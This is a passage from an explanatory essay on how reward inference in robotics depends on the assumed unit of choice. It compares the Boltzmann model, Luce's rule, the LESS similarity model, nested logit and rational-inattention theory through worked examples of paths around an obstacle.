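# Do people choose among coarse options or individual trajectories? The unit of choice in reward inference

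## How a reward is inferred from what people do

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. For example, when someone guides a robot arm holding a coffee mug around a laptop, software estimates from the motion how much that person cares about the laptop, speed, and any other features the designers chose to measure. The robot can then use the estimate in new situations. Roboticists adopted this approach because people find it hard to write a formula for what they want that works in every situation. Any such method needs a model of how people choose, and that model must specify which options the person was choosing between.

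*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how much predictions can depend on what counts as an option. A person has to get from a start to a goal around an obstacle, and there are two equally good paths, one to the left and one to the right. The Boltzmann model, which is standard in robotics, gives each a probability of 0.50. If two more paths are added on the right, nearly identical to the one already there and just as good, the model gives each of the four paths 0.25. The predicted probability of going left falls from 0.50 to 0.25, although neither the left path nor what the person wants has changed. Would a person really become half as likely to go left because there are now three barely different ways of going right?

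Having more paths on one side may make people more likely to go that way if they choose among exact paths, but surely not if they choose a side and work out the details as they walk. Bobu and colleagues point out that real spaces of movement are lopsided in the same way. An arm can move along a continuum of paths, most of which have many close neighbours, while a path that squeezes between two obstacles or runs near the limit of a joint has few.

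### The vocabulary

The terms come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the square the walker is standing on. An action is a single move from one state to the next. A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as one exact path from start to goal. A feature is a number calculated from a trajectory, such as its length or its smallest distance from the obstacle.

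A reward function R scores trajectories by how much the person wants them, usually based on their features. Its parameters θ are unknown, and inferring the reward means inferring them. In the simplest case, they are weights on the features. For example, a trajectory's reward might be θ₁ times its length plus θ₂ times its distance from the obstacle, and a person who hates detours would have a strongly negative θ₁.

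A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state, including states the person never reaches. The choice set, C, contains the alternatives the modeller assumes the person chose from. The unit of choice is the type of alternative in C, which might be actions, trajectories, groups of trajectories or whole policies.

### Luce's rule and the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model descends from a theory that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce attached to each alternative a positive number v, its desirability, and made the probability of choosing an alternative equal to its share of the total:

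P(a | C) = v(a) / Σ v(b), summing over every b in C

If people choose each alternative with probability proportional to its desirability, a person choosing between two alternatives with desirabilities of 3 and 2 picks the first 60% of the time. *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974) states that this rule applies only when no alternative is always chosen over another.

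Desirability has to be positive, whereas reward can be any number. Taking the exponential of the reward deals with that, and the result is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | C, θ) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(b))

For a continuum of trajectories, an integral replaces the sum. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the best alternative approaches 1. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this choice rule as the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning and AI alignment.

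A reasonable argument for the Boltzmann distribution starts with an observer who knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the Boltzmann distribution is the one that fits this knowledge while assuming nothing else (it has the highest entropy), and that a larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. But the derivation takes the choice set as given. The same argument gives left a probability of a quarter if the options are the four paths and a half if they are the two sides, and it provides no reason to prefer either set of options.

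Changing β does not fix this. When rewards are equal, the exponentials cancel, so the probability of going left stays at 0.25 for any β. More generally, n copies of a path with reward R together have the same probability as a single path with reward R + (ln n)/β. The three paths on the right are therefore equivalent to one path with a bonus of (ln 3)/β that the person never felt.

So far this concerns prediction. Inference runs the same formula backwards, by Bayes' rule. The observer begins with a belief over possible values of θ, sees a choice, and raises the probability of those values that made the choice likely:

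P(θ | a, C) ∝ P(a | C, θ) · P(θ)

How much an observer learns from the same action can depend on the choice set. Suppose two values of θ are equally probable beforehand. Under one, the person is indifferent between the sides. Under the other, the person prefers left, and the left path is worth one unit of reward more than any path on the right. Let β be 1, and suppose the person goes left. If the choice set holds four paths, one on the left and three on the right, an indifferent person goes left with probability 0.25 and a person who prefers left does so with probability 0.48. The observer's probability that the person prefers left then rises from 0.50 to 0.66. If the choice set holds just "left" and "right", the two probabilities of going left are 0.50 and 0.73, and the observer's probability rises only to 0.59. If the person goes right instead, it falls to 0.41 with four paths and to 0.35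 with two sides.

| What the observer puts in the choice set | Belief in a taste for left after the person goes left | Belief after the person goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Two sides | 0.59 | 0.35 |

If people choose between sides, an observer who assumes they choose among four paths infers too much from a walk to the left and too little from a walk to the right. Bobu and colleagues call these errors over-learning and under-learning. In both cases the observer updates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. When several demonstrations support different values of θ, though, these errors can change which value seems most likely.

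Programmers can't add up the rewards of every trajectory open to a robot arm, so they usually draw a finite sample of trajectories and add up the rewards of those. The number of near-copies a demonstration has in the sample then depends partly on chance.

### Irrelevant alternatives and red buses

The trouble with the extra paths goes back to a property of Luce's rule. Divide the probability of one alternative by that of another, and the total cancels:

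P(a | C) / P(b | C) = v(a) / v(b)

No third alternative appears in the ratio. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding water to the menu may make them pick both less often, but they will still pick tea twice as often as coffee. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is convenient because an observer can measure desirabilities in one choice set and use them in another, and it sounds reasonable for drinks.

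In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu, reviewing Luce's book, objected that Luce's rule fails when some of the alternatives are nearly the same. Economists now usually illustrate the objection with buses. In Blavatskyy's (2023) version, a traveller can go by car or by blue bus, and then a red bus is added that is identical to the blue one except for its colour. The car should keep its share, and the two buses should split the blue bus's share. If the car and the blue bus started at a half each, the new shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, so the car goes from being as popular as the blue bus to being twice as popular. Luce's rule keeps the ratio between them fixed, so it gives each of the three options a third.

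Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a sharper example with a train and three buses that differ only in colour. Offered the train and any one bus, the traveller takes the bus with probability 0.6. Offered all four, the traveller takes each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. No assignment of desirabilities can make each bus more likely than the train in a pair but less likely in the full set. The pairs require the desirabilities of a bus and the train to be in the ratio 3 to 2, which would make the train's share in the full set 2/11, or about 0.18, instead of 0.4.

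The literature on discrete choice calls this the duplicates problem, and the walker with three paths on the right faces the same problem with paths in place of buses. It damages Luce's rule less than it first appears to, because one can still apply the rule to "bus" and "train" and leave the choice of colour for afterwards. Gul and colleagues likewise say that independence survives if one finds what is really driving the choice. But the objection does rule out applying the formula to a list of alternatives just because it is convenient, such as the list of all possible trajectories, which is full of near-copies.

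Finding what drives the choice is hard, however, because whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser. On Gul and colleagues' definition, two sets of alternatives are duplicates when swapping one for the other does not change the probability of choosing any other alternative. A red bus and a blue bus are not duplicates for a traveller who cares about colour, even if they are otherwise identical. Similarly, two routes round an obstacle may match on every feature that a roboticist programmed in and still differ in something the walker cares about.

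### Feedback as a choice from a set

People give robots many sorts of evidence about what they want, and most of it doesn't look like picking from a menu. Jeon and colleagues argue that one can treat a great deal of it that way all the same. Their formalism, reward-rational choice, has two ingredients. One is the choice set C. The other is a grounding function, ψ, which links each alternative in C to a trajectory of the robot, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. It is needed because reward functions score trajectories, and a good deal of human feedback (a sentence, a shove, a press of a button) isn't one. The Boltzmann model then applies to the grounded alternatives:

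P(c | C, θ) ∝ exp(β · expected reward of ψ(c))

When a person demonstrates to a robot how to cross a room, the choice set C contains every trajectory the person could have shown. The grounding function leaves these unchanged because a demonstration is already a trajectory. In a comparison, C contains the two trajectories the robot displays, and the person picks one. When the person can switch the robot off, C contains "press the switch" and "do nothing". Doing nothing grounds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing the switch grounds to the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still until time runs out. Under this model, pressing the switch gives information about θ because it means the person preferred a robot standing still to the rest of its plan.

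Jeon and colleagues use a small grid world to show how the choice set affects what an observer infers. A robot must reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one around the rug to the one across it, the observer learns that crossing the rug is bad but learns nothing about the goal. If the person instead demonstrates a path around the rug, the observer also learns that the goal is worth reaching, because the assumed choice set now includes paths that never get there. Nobody showed the person these additional paths, and the person may never have thought of them.

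The same act can fit more than one choice set. Suppose a person improves a robot's trajectory. Earlier researchers treated the improved version as a demonstration, chosen from every possible trajectory. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a comparison, in which the only alternative is the robot's original. Or suppose the person who pressed the switch could have nudged the arm instead. The observer then learns more from the press, because the person also passed up the nudge.

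The modeller usually has to assume the set of options a person chose from, because a recording of someone's hand on a switch, for example, doesn't show what else they might have done. Comparisons are the exception, since the experimenter shows the person both trajectories. In other cases, Jeon and colleagues warn about this set that "since it is not explicitly observed, we may get it wrong", and that the inferred reward may be worse as a result. The unit of choice is part of the same assumption. Jeon and colleagues' formalism has a variant in which people choose single actions and weigh each by the reward it leads to in the long run, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have also extended the Boltzmann model to whole policies.

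### Two ways for a choice to be coarse

Saying that people choose among coarse options rather than exact trajectories can mean two different things. One is that they group trajectories into clusters, each containing trajectories that are alike in the features that matter to the person, like the three paths to the right of the obstacle. LESS, the model that Bobu and colleagues propose, takes a similar approach by lowering a trajectory's probability according to how many similar trajectories exist.

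The other is that people bundle together successive steps. They start a routine and let it run. Much of the literature on choice uses "option" for any alternative whatever, but in reinforcement learning the word has a narrower meaning, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, made precise. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical description of acting step by step in an uncertain world.) An option has three parts:

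- an initiation set I, the states in which one can start it;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action while it runs;
- a termination condition T, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there. (Sutton and colleagues write β for this; it has nothing to do with rationality.)

Opening a door is an example of an option. It can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. At each step, the policy selects an action, the world moves to a new state s, and the option either ends, with probability T(s), or continues with another action from the same policy. When it ends, the person picks another option. A single action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step, so a modeller who works with options can still include choices between single actions.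 Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (BIHRL), a 2018 method, infers rewards on the assumption that people choose among options.

Sutton and colleagues open with a traveller deciding whether to visit a distant city, and such a journey can show both kinds of coarseness. If we listed every complete journey from the front door to the hotel, exact to the footstep and the lane change, an enormous number would be the same drive down the same motorway with the overtaking done in different places. These drives are almost equally good for a traveller who cares about time, cost and comfort, so they form a cluster. The journeys by air form another. A Boltzmann model over exact journeys will be biased towards driving if there are more ways to drive than to fly, just as it was biased towards the right of the obstacle.

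The traveller who flies calls a taxi, rides to the airport, and boards the plane. Each of these stages is an option. For example, "ride to the airport" can start when a taxi is at the door, has a policy for what to do on the way, and stops at the departure hall.

Options and clusters group journeys differently. Taking a minibus is a different option from taking a taxi, but if the minibus takes as long, costs as much and is no less comfortable, the two journeys fall in the same cluster. A single option can also produce journeys in different clusters, because it fixes how the traveller will respond to whatever happens but not what happens. "Drive to the city" can lead to a clear run of three hours or a miserable one of six, and these are in different clusters because the traveller minds the difference.

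The two ideas also lead an observer to different conclusions. Suppose the taxi gets stuck in a jam beside a railway station, and the traveller stays in it even though the train would reach the airport sooner. An observer who takes the unit of choice to be the action sees a new decision to stay in the taxi every minute, and gathers a good deal of evidence that the traveller dislikes trains. An observer who takes it to be the option sees one decision, made at the front door before the jam, and learns almost nothing from the waiting. Clusters affect how the observer interprets that decision at the front door. The taxi could take dozens of slightly different routes through the side streets, but there is only one railway line. If the observer counts each route separately, the Boltzmann model makes a taxi ride likely from the start, so choosing one is weak evidence that the traveller likes taxis.

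## Theory: choosing among clusters of similar trajectories

A model in which people choose among clusters has to turn "these paths are much the same" into arithmetic. LESS (the name stands for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections) does so by adapting the attribute rule, which Gul and colleagues devised for the duplicates problem. The attribute rule applies Luce's formula twice. The person first picks an attribute, such as "goes by rail", with probability proportional to its desirability, and then picks one of the alternatives that have it:

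P(a) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(y)] · [s(x, a) / Σ s(x, b)]

The outer sum runs over the attributes x that alternative a has. The desirability of an attribute is w, and s(x, a) is the degree to which a has x, usually 1 or 0. In the denominators, y runs over every attribute present in the choice set and b over every alternative.

Suppose the traveller can take the train or one of the three buses, and "bus" has a desirability of 3 and "train" 2. The traveller chooses "bus" with probability 0.6 and then picks one of the three at random, so each bus has probability 0.2 and the train has 0.4. If only one bus is available alongside the train, that bus has probability 0.6. No single assignment of desirabilities could produce both results under Luce's rule.

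Because an alternative can have several attributes, the rule also covers partial overlap. In another of Gul and colleagues' examples, airline r flies to two cities, airline s only to the first and airline t only to the second, so s and t together duplicate r, though neither does alone. The traveller likes the cities equally and doesn't care about the airline. Offered r and s, the traveller wants the second city half the time and has to take r. The other half of the time, the traveller wants the first city and picks either airline at random. The traveller therefore chooses r 3/4 of the time, and likewise when offered r and t. Offered all three, the traveller chooses r 1/2 of the time, where Luce's rule would predict 3/5 from the two pairs.

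### From attributes to trajectories

Bobu and colleagues get from airlines to trajectories in two steps. In the first, they treat a trajectory's whole list of feature values, φ(ξ), as its single attribute, with a desirability equal to the exponential of its reward. Trajectories with the same features then share an attribute and divide its probability equally:

P(ξ) = [exp(R(φ(ξ))) / Σ exp(R(φ))] · 1/n(ξ)

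The sum runs over the distinct feature lists in the choice set, and n(ξ) is the number of trajectories with the same features as ξ. (The rationality parameter β is 1 here and below, unless it appears in a formula.) If no two trajectories share their features, n is always 1 and the formula is the Boltzmann model. If the three paths to the right of the obstacle have identical features and the left path has different ones, the left path gets probability 1/2 and each path on the right gets 1/6.

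An exact match is too strict a test for real movement. Two paths a millimetre apart have slightly different features, so the formula would count them as separate alternatives and bring the original problem back. In the second step, Bobu and colleagues therefore replace the count n with a total of similarities. A function s(φ(ξ), ξ′) is largest when ξ′ has the same features as ξ and falls as their features move apart. Adding it up over all trajectories gives LESS:

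p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

The integral measures how crowded the feature space is around ξ. Three identical trajectories far from all others each have three times the density of a lone trajectory, so in that case the formula agrees with the count. In other cases, LESS has no strict clusters because similarity decreases gradually. One trajectory can resemble a second, and the second a third, while the first and third have little in common.

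### The bandwidth

For s, Bobu and colleagues use a bell-shaped function of the distance between two feature lists, known as a kernel:

s(φ(ξ), ξ′) = (1 / σ√(2π)) · exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. At a distance of σ the similarity is 61% of its maximum, at 2σ it is 14%, and at 3σ it is 1%.

A great deal depends on σ. Suppose the left path passes 1 metre to the left of the obstacle, the other three pass 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres to the right, sideways position is the only feature, and all four paths are equally good. LESS then predicts the following:

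| Bandwidth σ, in metres | Probability of going left |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1.14 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.25 |

When the bandwidth σ is very small, each path resembles only itself, and when it is very large, all four resemble each other about equally. In both cases the densities are equal and cancel, so LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model. The two models differ only when σ is larger than the gaps within a group of paths and smaller than the gaps between groups.

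To choose σ automatically, Bobu and colleagues draw a sample of trajectories and look for the value that maximises

Σ log( Σ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) )

where both sums run over the sample. As printed, this criterion has no maximum. The inner sum includes the similarity of ξ to itself, which is 1/(σ√(2π)), and that grows without limit as σ shrinks. The best bandwidth would be as close to zero as one likes, and at that point LESS is the Boltzmann model again. The usual repair is to leave each trajectory out of its own sum. Bobu and colleagues find clear differences between the two models, so they presumably did this or searched a limited range of σ.

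In the example with four paths, the repaired criterion selects a σ of about 1.14 metres, which is why that value is in the table. The bandwidth is this wide because the lone path on the left would have almost no neighbours with a narrower one. The drawback is that left and right are treated as somewhat similar, and the probability of going left falls to 0.39. The repair also fails if every trajectory in the sample has exactly the same features as another, which can easily happen on a grid.

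A more basic worry is that the criterion finds the bandwidth that best describes how the sampled trajectories are spread out, without using any human choices. There is no obvious reason to expect that bandwidth to match the distance at which a person stops caring about the difference between two paths.

### Two stages, and a dial between them

The comparison with the Boltzmann model becomes much easier if the trajectories fall into clean clusters, with identical features inside each cluster. Both models then describe a person who picks a cluster c and afterwards picks a trajectory from it at random. They differ only in the first stage, where |c| is the number of trajectories in the cluster:

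Boltzmann model: P(c) ∝ |c| · exp(R(c))

Pure cluster choice: P(c) ∝ exp(R(c))

So the Boltzmann model is itself a model of choice among clusters, one in which people favour a cluster in proportion to its size.

A modeller can combine choice among coarse options with choice among individual trajectories by using nested logit, a model from the 1970s that economists use to predict choices such as how people travel. The modeller sorts the alternatives into groups, or nests, and can put nests inside nests. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024), in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, describe a commuter who compares routes and departure times for one mode of transport more readily than the car with the train.

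Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, writes the nested logit formula with two rationality parameters, β for choices within a nest and μ for choices between nests. (β can differ from nest to nest, but one value will do here.) A nest has the value

V(c) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β·R(ξ)), summing over every ξ in c

and the person picks it with probability proportional to exp(μ·V(c)). If all the trajectories in a nest have the same reward R(c), the value works out as R(c) + (ln |c|)/β. Setting μ to 1 and writing λ for μ/β then gives

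P(c) ∝ |c|^λ · exp(R(c))

This is the Boltzmann model when λ is 1, and it becomes pure cluster choice as λ approaches 0. With one path on the left, three on the right and equal rewards, the probability of going left is 0.37 when λ is 0.5. If the trajectories within a cluster differ in reward, a λ close to 0 also implies that the person reliably finds the best one, because β is then very large.

A low λ means that the trajectories in a cluster share most of the noise in how a person judges their rewards. Suppose each alternative gets its true reward plus some random noise, and the person picks the highest total. If the noise is independent for every alternative and follows the Gumbel distribution, this gives the Boltzmann model exactly. Three paths on the right then have three chances of a high draw, while the single path on the left has one. That makes sense if people misjudge each exact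 path separately. But if they misjudge sides, perhaps because the right looks clearer at a glance, the three paths share the same noise and have only one chance between them.

In the attribute rule, "bus" has a desirability of 3 however many buses there are, whereas in nested logit with λ above 0, a nest gains weight with every bus added to it. Gul and colleagues consider this a flaw in nested logit because its weights can't then serve as stable measures of desire. It may be an advantage for robotics, because the effect of cluster size can be estimated from data.

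### What one demonstration shows

The same models can be inverted to infer a reward. Suppose cluster L contains one trajectory and cluster R contains three, and θ has two possible values that are equally probable beforehand. Under θ₁, L has a reward of 1 and R has a reward of 0, and under θ₂ the rewards are swapped.

If the person demonstrates the path in L, the Boltzmann model gives that a probability of e/(e + 3), or 0.48, under θ₁ and 1/(1 + 3e), or 0.11, under θ₂. Belief in θ₁ rises to 0.81. Under pure cluster choice the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and belief in θ₁ rises to 0.73. A demonstration in R gives the opposite pattern:

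| Model the observer uses | Belief in θ₁ after a demonstration in L | Belief in θ₂ after a demonstration in R |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Pure cluster choice | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If people really choose clusters, the observer with the Boltzmann model learns too much from the sparse cluster and too little from the crowded one. Bobu and colleagues make this claim in general terms, explaining that a demonstration in a crowded region has many good alternatives nearby, which lowers its probability under the Boltzmann model, and that the reverse holds in a sparse region.

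The claim is often right, but that argument for it doesn't work. It is tempting to reason that the Boltzmann model makes sparse clusters improbable, so a demonstration in one comes as a surprise, and surprises should change beliefs a lot. Bayes' rule, however, depends on how much more probable the demonstration is under one θ than under another. A demonstration that is improbable under both, to the same degree, changes nothing. Written as odds, the update is

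odds of θ₁ after = odds before · exp(R₁(c) − R₂(c)) · Z₂/Z₁

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards under the two values of θ. Each Z is the denominator of the choice formula, Σ m(c′)·exp(R(c′)), where m(c′) is the cluster's size in the Boltzmann model and 1 in pure cluster choice. The demonstrated cluster's size cancels everywhere except in the Zs, where it affects only one of many terms.

The rule can fail once there are three clusters. Suppose a person can get past an obstacle through a narrow gap on the left (cluster a, one trajectory), across open floor on the right (cluster b, three trajectories) or by stepping over it (cluster c, one trajectory). Under θ₁ the person wants to go round, so a and b have a reward of 1 and c has 0. Under θ₂ the person wants to step over, so only c has a reward of 1. If the person goes through the gap, the odds in favour of θ₁ are 1.99 under pure cluster choice but only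 1.54 under the Boltzmann model. An observer using the Boltzmann model therefore under-learns, even though the demonstration came from a sparse cluster. On that model, someone who wants to go round should mostly end up on the open floor, because it has more trajectories, so going through the gap is weaker evidence of wanting to go round.

The general rule follows from dividing one set of odds by the other:

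Boltzmann odds / cluster odds = (expected cluster size under θ₂) / (expected cluster size under θ₁)

"Expected cluster size" is the average size of the cluster that a person with a given θ would pick under pure cluster choice. In the example it is 1.84 for θ₁ and 1.42 for θ₂, and the ratio 1.42/1.84 is 0.77, the same as 1.54/1.99. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model always leans more towards the θ with the smaller expected cluster size than an observer who uses the cluster model does. With two clusters, a demonstration in the smaller one always favours that θ too, so Bobu and colleagues' claim holds, but it can fail with three or more clusters.

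The two models can even disagree about which reward a demonstration supports. If θ₁ gives the open floor a reward of 2 and everything else stays the same, the odds for θ₁ after the person goes through the gap are 1.15 under pure cluster choice and 0.71 under the Boltzmann model. An observer who assumes cluster choice would take the demonstration as slight evidence that the person wants to go round, while one who assumes the Boltzmann model would take it as evidence that they want to step over.

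The right-hand side of the rule doesn't include the demonstrated cluster, so every demonstration multiplies the odds by the same factor. In the example with L and R, that factor is 1.60 in favour of θ₁. If the person goes left once and right once, an observer who assumes cluster choice returns to even odds, while an observer with the Boltzmann model has odds of 2.56, or a belief of 0.72, that the person prefers left. More demonstrations, evenly split between left and right, would make the Boltzmann observer more and more certain of a preference that the person doesn't have.

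### Counting a continuum

Cluster sizes of 1 and 3 make sense for paths on a diagram. A real arm or walker has infinitely many trajectories on each side, so the modeller has to measure them by some kind of volume. That volume depends on the choice of coordinates.

Suppose a walker can pass an obstacle at any distance up to 1 metre and likes all distances equally. If a program stores each path by its distance d, the paths within half a metre take up half the range, and the Boltzmann model gives them a total probability of 0.50. If the program stores d² instead, the same paths take up a quarter of the range and get 0.25, even though the walker, the paths and the rewards are unchanged. The same problem arises with robot arms, because a programmer can describe a movement by the joint angles or by the position of the hand, and equal changes in joint angle don't produce equal changes in hand position.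 Pitis notes that extending the Boltzmann form to a continuous space requires a reference measure, which defines the size of each set of paths, and that choosing one is a further modelling decision.

If a programmer replaces the continuum of trajectories with a finite sample, a region counts as large when the sampling procedure produces many trajectories in it.

LESS removes much of this dependence because it divides by a density that changes with how the programmer counts trajectories. With many samples and a narrow bandwidth, the density cancels the effect of the counting, leaving a Boltzmann distribution with a uniform base measure over the features. In the example, if distance is the feature, LESS gives about 0.50 however the program stores its paths. If squared distance is the feature, LESS gives about 0.25. The result therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but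 for features rather than trajectories.

Comparing trajectories by their features is an improvement on comparing them by their coordinates, since roboticists usually think harder about features. But seemingly minor decisions, such as the choice of units, still affect which trajectories count as similar. The kernel uses a single σ for all features together, so recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes it count a hundred times as much against the others. And when one feature is a distance and another is a sum of squared speeds, as in Bobu and colleagues' work with a robot arm, there is no natural way to weigh one against the other.

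### Why people might ignore near-copies

So far the argument for clusters has rested on the intuition that counting near-copies separately is odd. Economists have a more principled argument, which starts from the effort of paying attention. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study a person with uncertain beliefs about how good each alternative is. The person can learn more in any way they like before choosing, but learning lowers their utility in proportion to the expected drop in their uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to resolve it.

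If the person spends this attention as well as possible, the probability of choosing alternative i comes out as

P(i) = q(i)·exp(R(i)/κ) / Σ q(j)·exp(R(j)/κ)

Here κ is the penalty per unit of information, so 1/κ corresponds to the rationality parameter β. The weight q(i) is the probability that the person will choose i, averaged over every situation they think possible, so it reflects what they believed before gathering information. If all the alternatives seem interchangeable at the start, the weights are equal and the formula is the Boltzmann model.

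Matějka and McKay prove that if a copy of one alternative is added, and the person knows in advance that the two are equally good, though perhaps not how good, then the pair together is chosen with the same probability as the single alternative was before. Trying to find out which of the two is better would waste effort, because neither is. The person therefore asks questions only about the differences that matter, and adding the red bus doesn't make them less likely to choose the train.

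This means that the walker's unit of choice depends on their beliefs, even when the geometry of the paths is the same. A walker who can see that the three paths on the right are equally good will treat them as one. But if the walker suspects that any of the four paths might be icy, independently of the others, they have a reason to check each one, and the Boltzmann model over four paths describes them correctly.

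Matějka and McKay extend the result to alternatives that are similar but not identical. In their example, a train always gives a payoff of 0.5, while a red bus and a blue bus each give 1 if fast and 0 if slow, with even chances. If the two buses are always fast or slow together, the traveller takes a bus half the time. If one bus is fast whenever the other is slow, the traveller ignores the train and works out which bus is fast. In general, the more closely two alternatives' payoffs move together, the smaller their combined share of choices. They also cite earlier work by Matějka and Christopher Sims, in which people facing a continuous range of actions may limit themselves to a few separate ones to save attention, which is close to what a cluster model assumes about trajectories.

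The theory only partly reproduces LESS, because it fixes the combined share of a set of copies but leaves open the split between them, which LESS makes even. It also allows a new alternative to make an old one more popular, which cannot happen under nested logit or pure cluster choice. Suppose a person usually takes a safe alternative without looking into a risky one. A third alternative is then added that could turn out very well or very badly, depending on the same unknown fact as the risky one. Learning that fact becomes worthwhile, and sometimes the person learns that the risky alternative is the best of the three. The axioms in *The Luce model with replicas* (Faro, 2023), which repair Luce's rule by allowing for copies, rule this effect out.

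The argument from attention is limited as evidence for clusters. It describes the best way to allocate attention, which may not be how people allocate it, and Matějka and McKay say that their results depend crucially on the particular measure they use for the cost of attention. The same theory also supports a competing account. In *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018) show that a person who allocates attention optimally will consider only some of the available alternatives. Such a person could be comparing a very small number of individual trajectories.

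### When the Boltzmann form is justified

Pitis asks what would make the Boltzmann form the right one, and gives axioms for an agent that picks actions with probability proportional to some function of their long-run reward. Two of the axioms are standard requirements of rational choice under uncertainty. The two that matter most here, monotonicity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, concern choice itself. Under monotonicity, better actions get higher probability, and improving an action never makes the whole choice set worse. Independence is assumed in a strong form, where the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their rewards.

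Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' choice probabilities when their rewards differ by d. With at least three actions, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(β·d), which give the Boltzmann model.

A second part of the independence axiom requires that the probability of an action depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. Together with the other axioms, this implies that the value of a choice set is (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·R), which is the value of a nest in nested logit. A set of n equally good actions is then worth (ln n)/β more than one of them alone. This is the same bonus that three paths on the right get over one. Pitis interprets it as the value of being able to choose, which is much more plausible for three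 different restaurants than for three paths a few centimetres apart.

Pitis accepts this and gives an example where the Boltzmann form goes wrong. A language model has 11 equally good candidate responses, and ten are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann form gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one different response 9%. The recommended remedy is nested logit with the paraphrases in one nest. The axioms therefore justify the Boltzmann model only when the alternatives are independent of each other, and the trajectories in a full list are far from independent.

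Two further points limit what we can conclude about people from the axioms. Pitis offers them as a guide to how an artificial agent should choose, while Luce was trying to describe how humans do choose. The axioms also apply to single actions, one state at a time, and Pitis leaves open whether independence among actions implies independence among whole trajectories.

### Who decides which trajectories are similar?

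Every cluster model needs someone to decide which trajectories belong together, and in robotics that is usually the designer. This is the main objection to LESS, and the example that motivated it shows the difficulty. Suppose the features are a path's length and its smallest distance from the obstacle. The left path and the three on the right can have the same values for both. LESS then treats all four as copies and gives each a probability of 0.25, as the Boltzmann model does. To get the intended answer, the designer has to add a feature for which side the path takes, even if the walker has no preference between sides.

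Bobu and colleagues recognize that similarity can depend on features that don't affect reward, and in one simulation they add a trajectory's average position as such a feature. But it is hard to say when to stop adding them. Each new feature can split a cluster, and in the worst case, they acknowledge, a feature that the designer left out separates every trajectory from every other in the person's mind. Someone who follows LESS would then behave much as the Boltzmann model predicts. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a designer who doesn't trust the features can measure similarity between the trajectories themselves, but this again raises the question of which coordinates to use.

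The objection applies to the Boltzmann model too. A designer who treats every trajectory as a separate alternative is also making a decision about similarity, and the assumption that people regard no two trajectories as similar is rather extreme.

Gul and colleagues think the groups must instead be learned from behaviour, since which alternatives are duplicates depends on the chooser. They prove that choice probabilities uniquely determine the attributes and their desirabilities if the observer knows those probabilities for a rich enough variety of choice sets. Sudano (2024), in *Categorize and randomize*, studies a person who sorts alternatives into separate classes, picks a class at random and then picks an item from it, and gives conditions under which an analyst can detect the sorting from the choices. Pitis suggests a simple check, which is to fix two actions and see whether the ratio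 of their probabilities changes when other actions are added or removed.

All of this requires choices from more than one choice set, and a robot that watches someone move around a room typically has only one. Suppose a walker goes left half the time when there is one path on the left and three on the right. The walker might be choosing between sides and like them equally, or might be choosing among four exact paths and like the left one more than each of the others, by a reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching more walks through the same room can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone has to add or remove near-copies of a path while keeping the rewards fixed, as Bobu and colleagues did in an online study.

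## Theory: single actions, multi-step options and whole policies

The cluster models treat a walk round an obstacle as one choice, made at the start. But at every step the walker could still turn back, stop or take a wider path, so some models have the person choose again at each step. In others, the person makes one decision that covers many steps, or decides in advance what to do in every situation.

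### Noise at each step or over the whole route

The finest unit of choice is the single action. In the action-level Boltzmann model, a person in state s picks action a with probability

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking a and then carrying on. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with a Boltzmann model over whole trajectories. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual name for inferring rewards from behaviour.) Their example has three equally good paths from A to B. At A the road forks. One branch is path 3, and the other forks again into paths 1 and 2.

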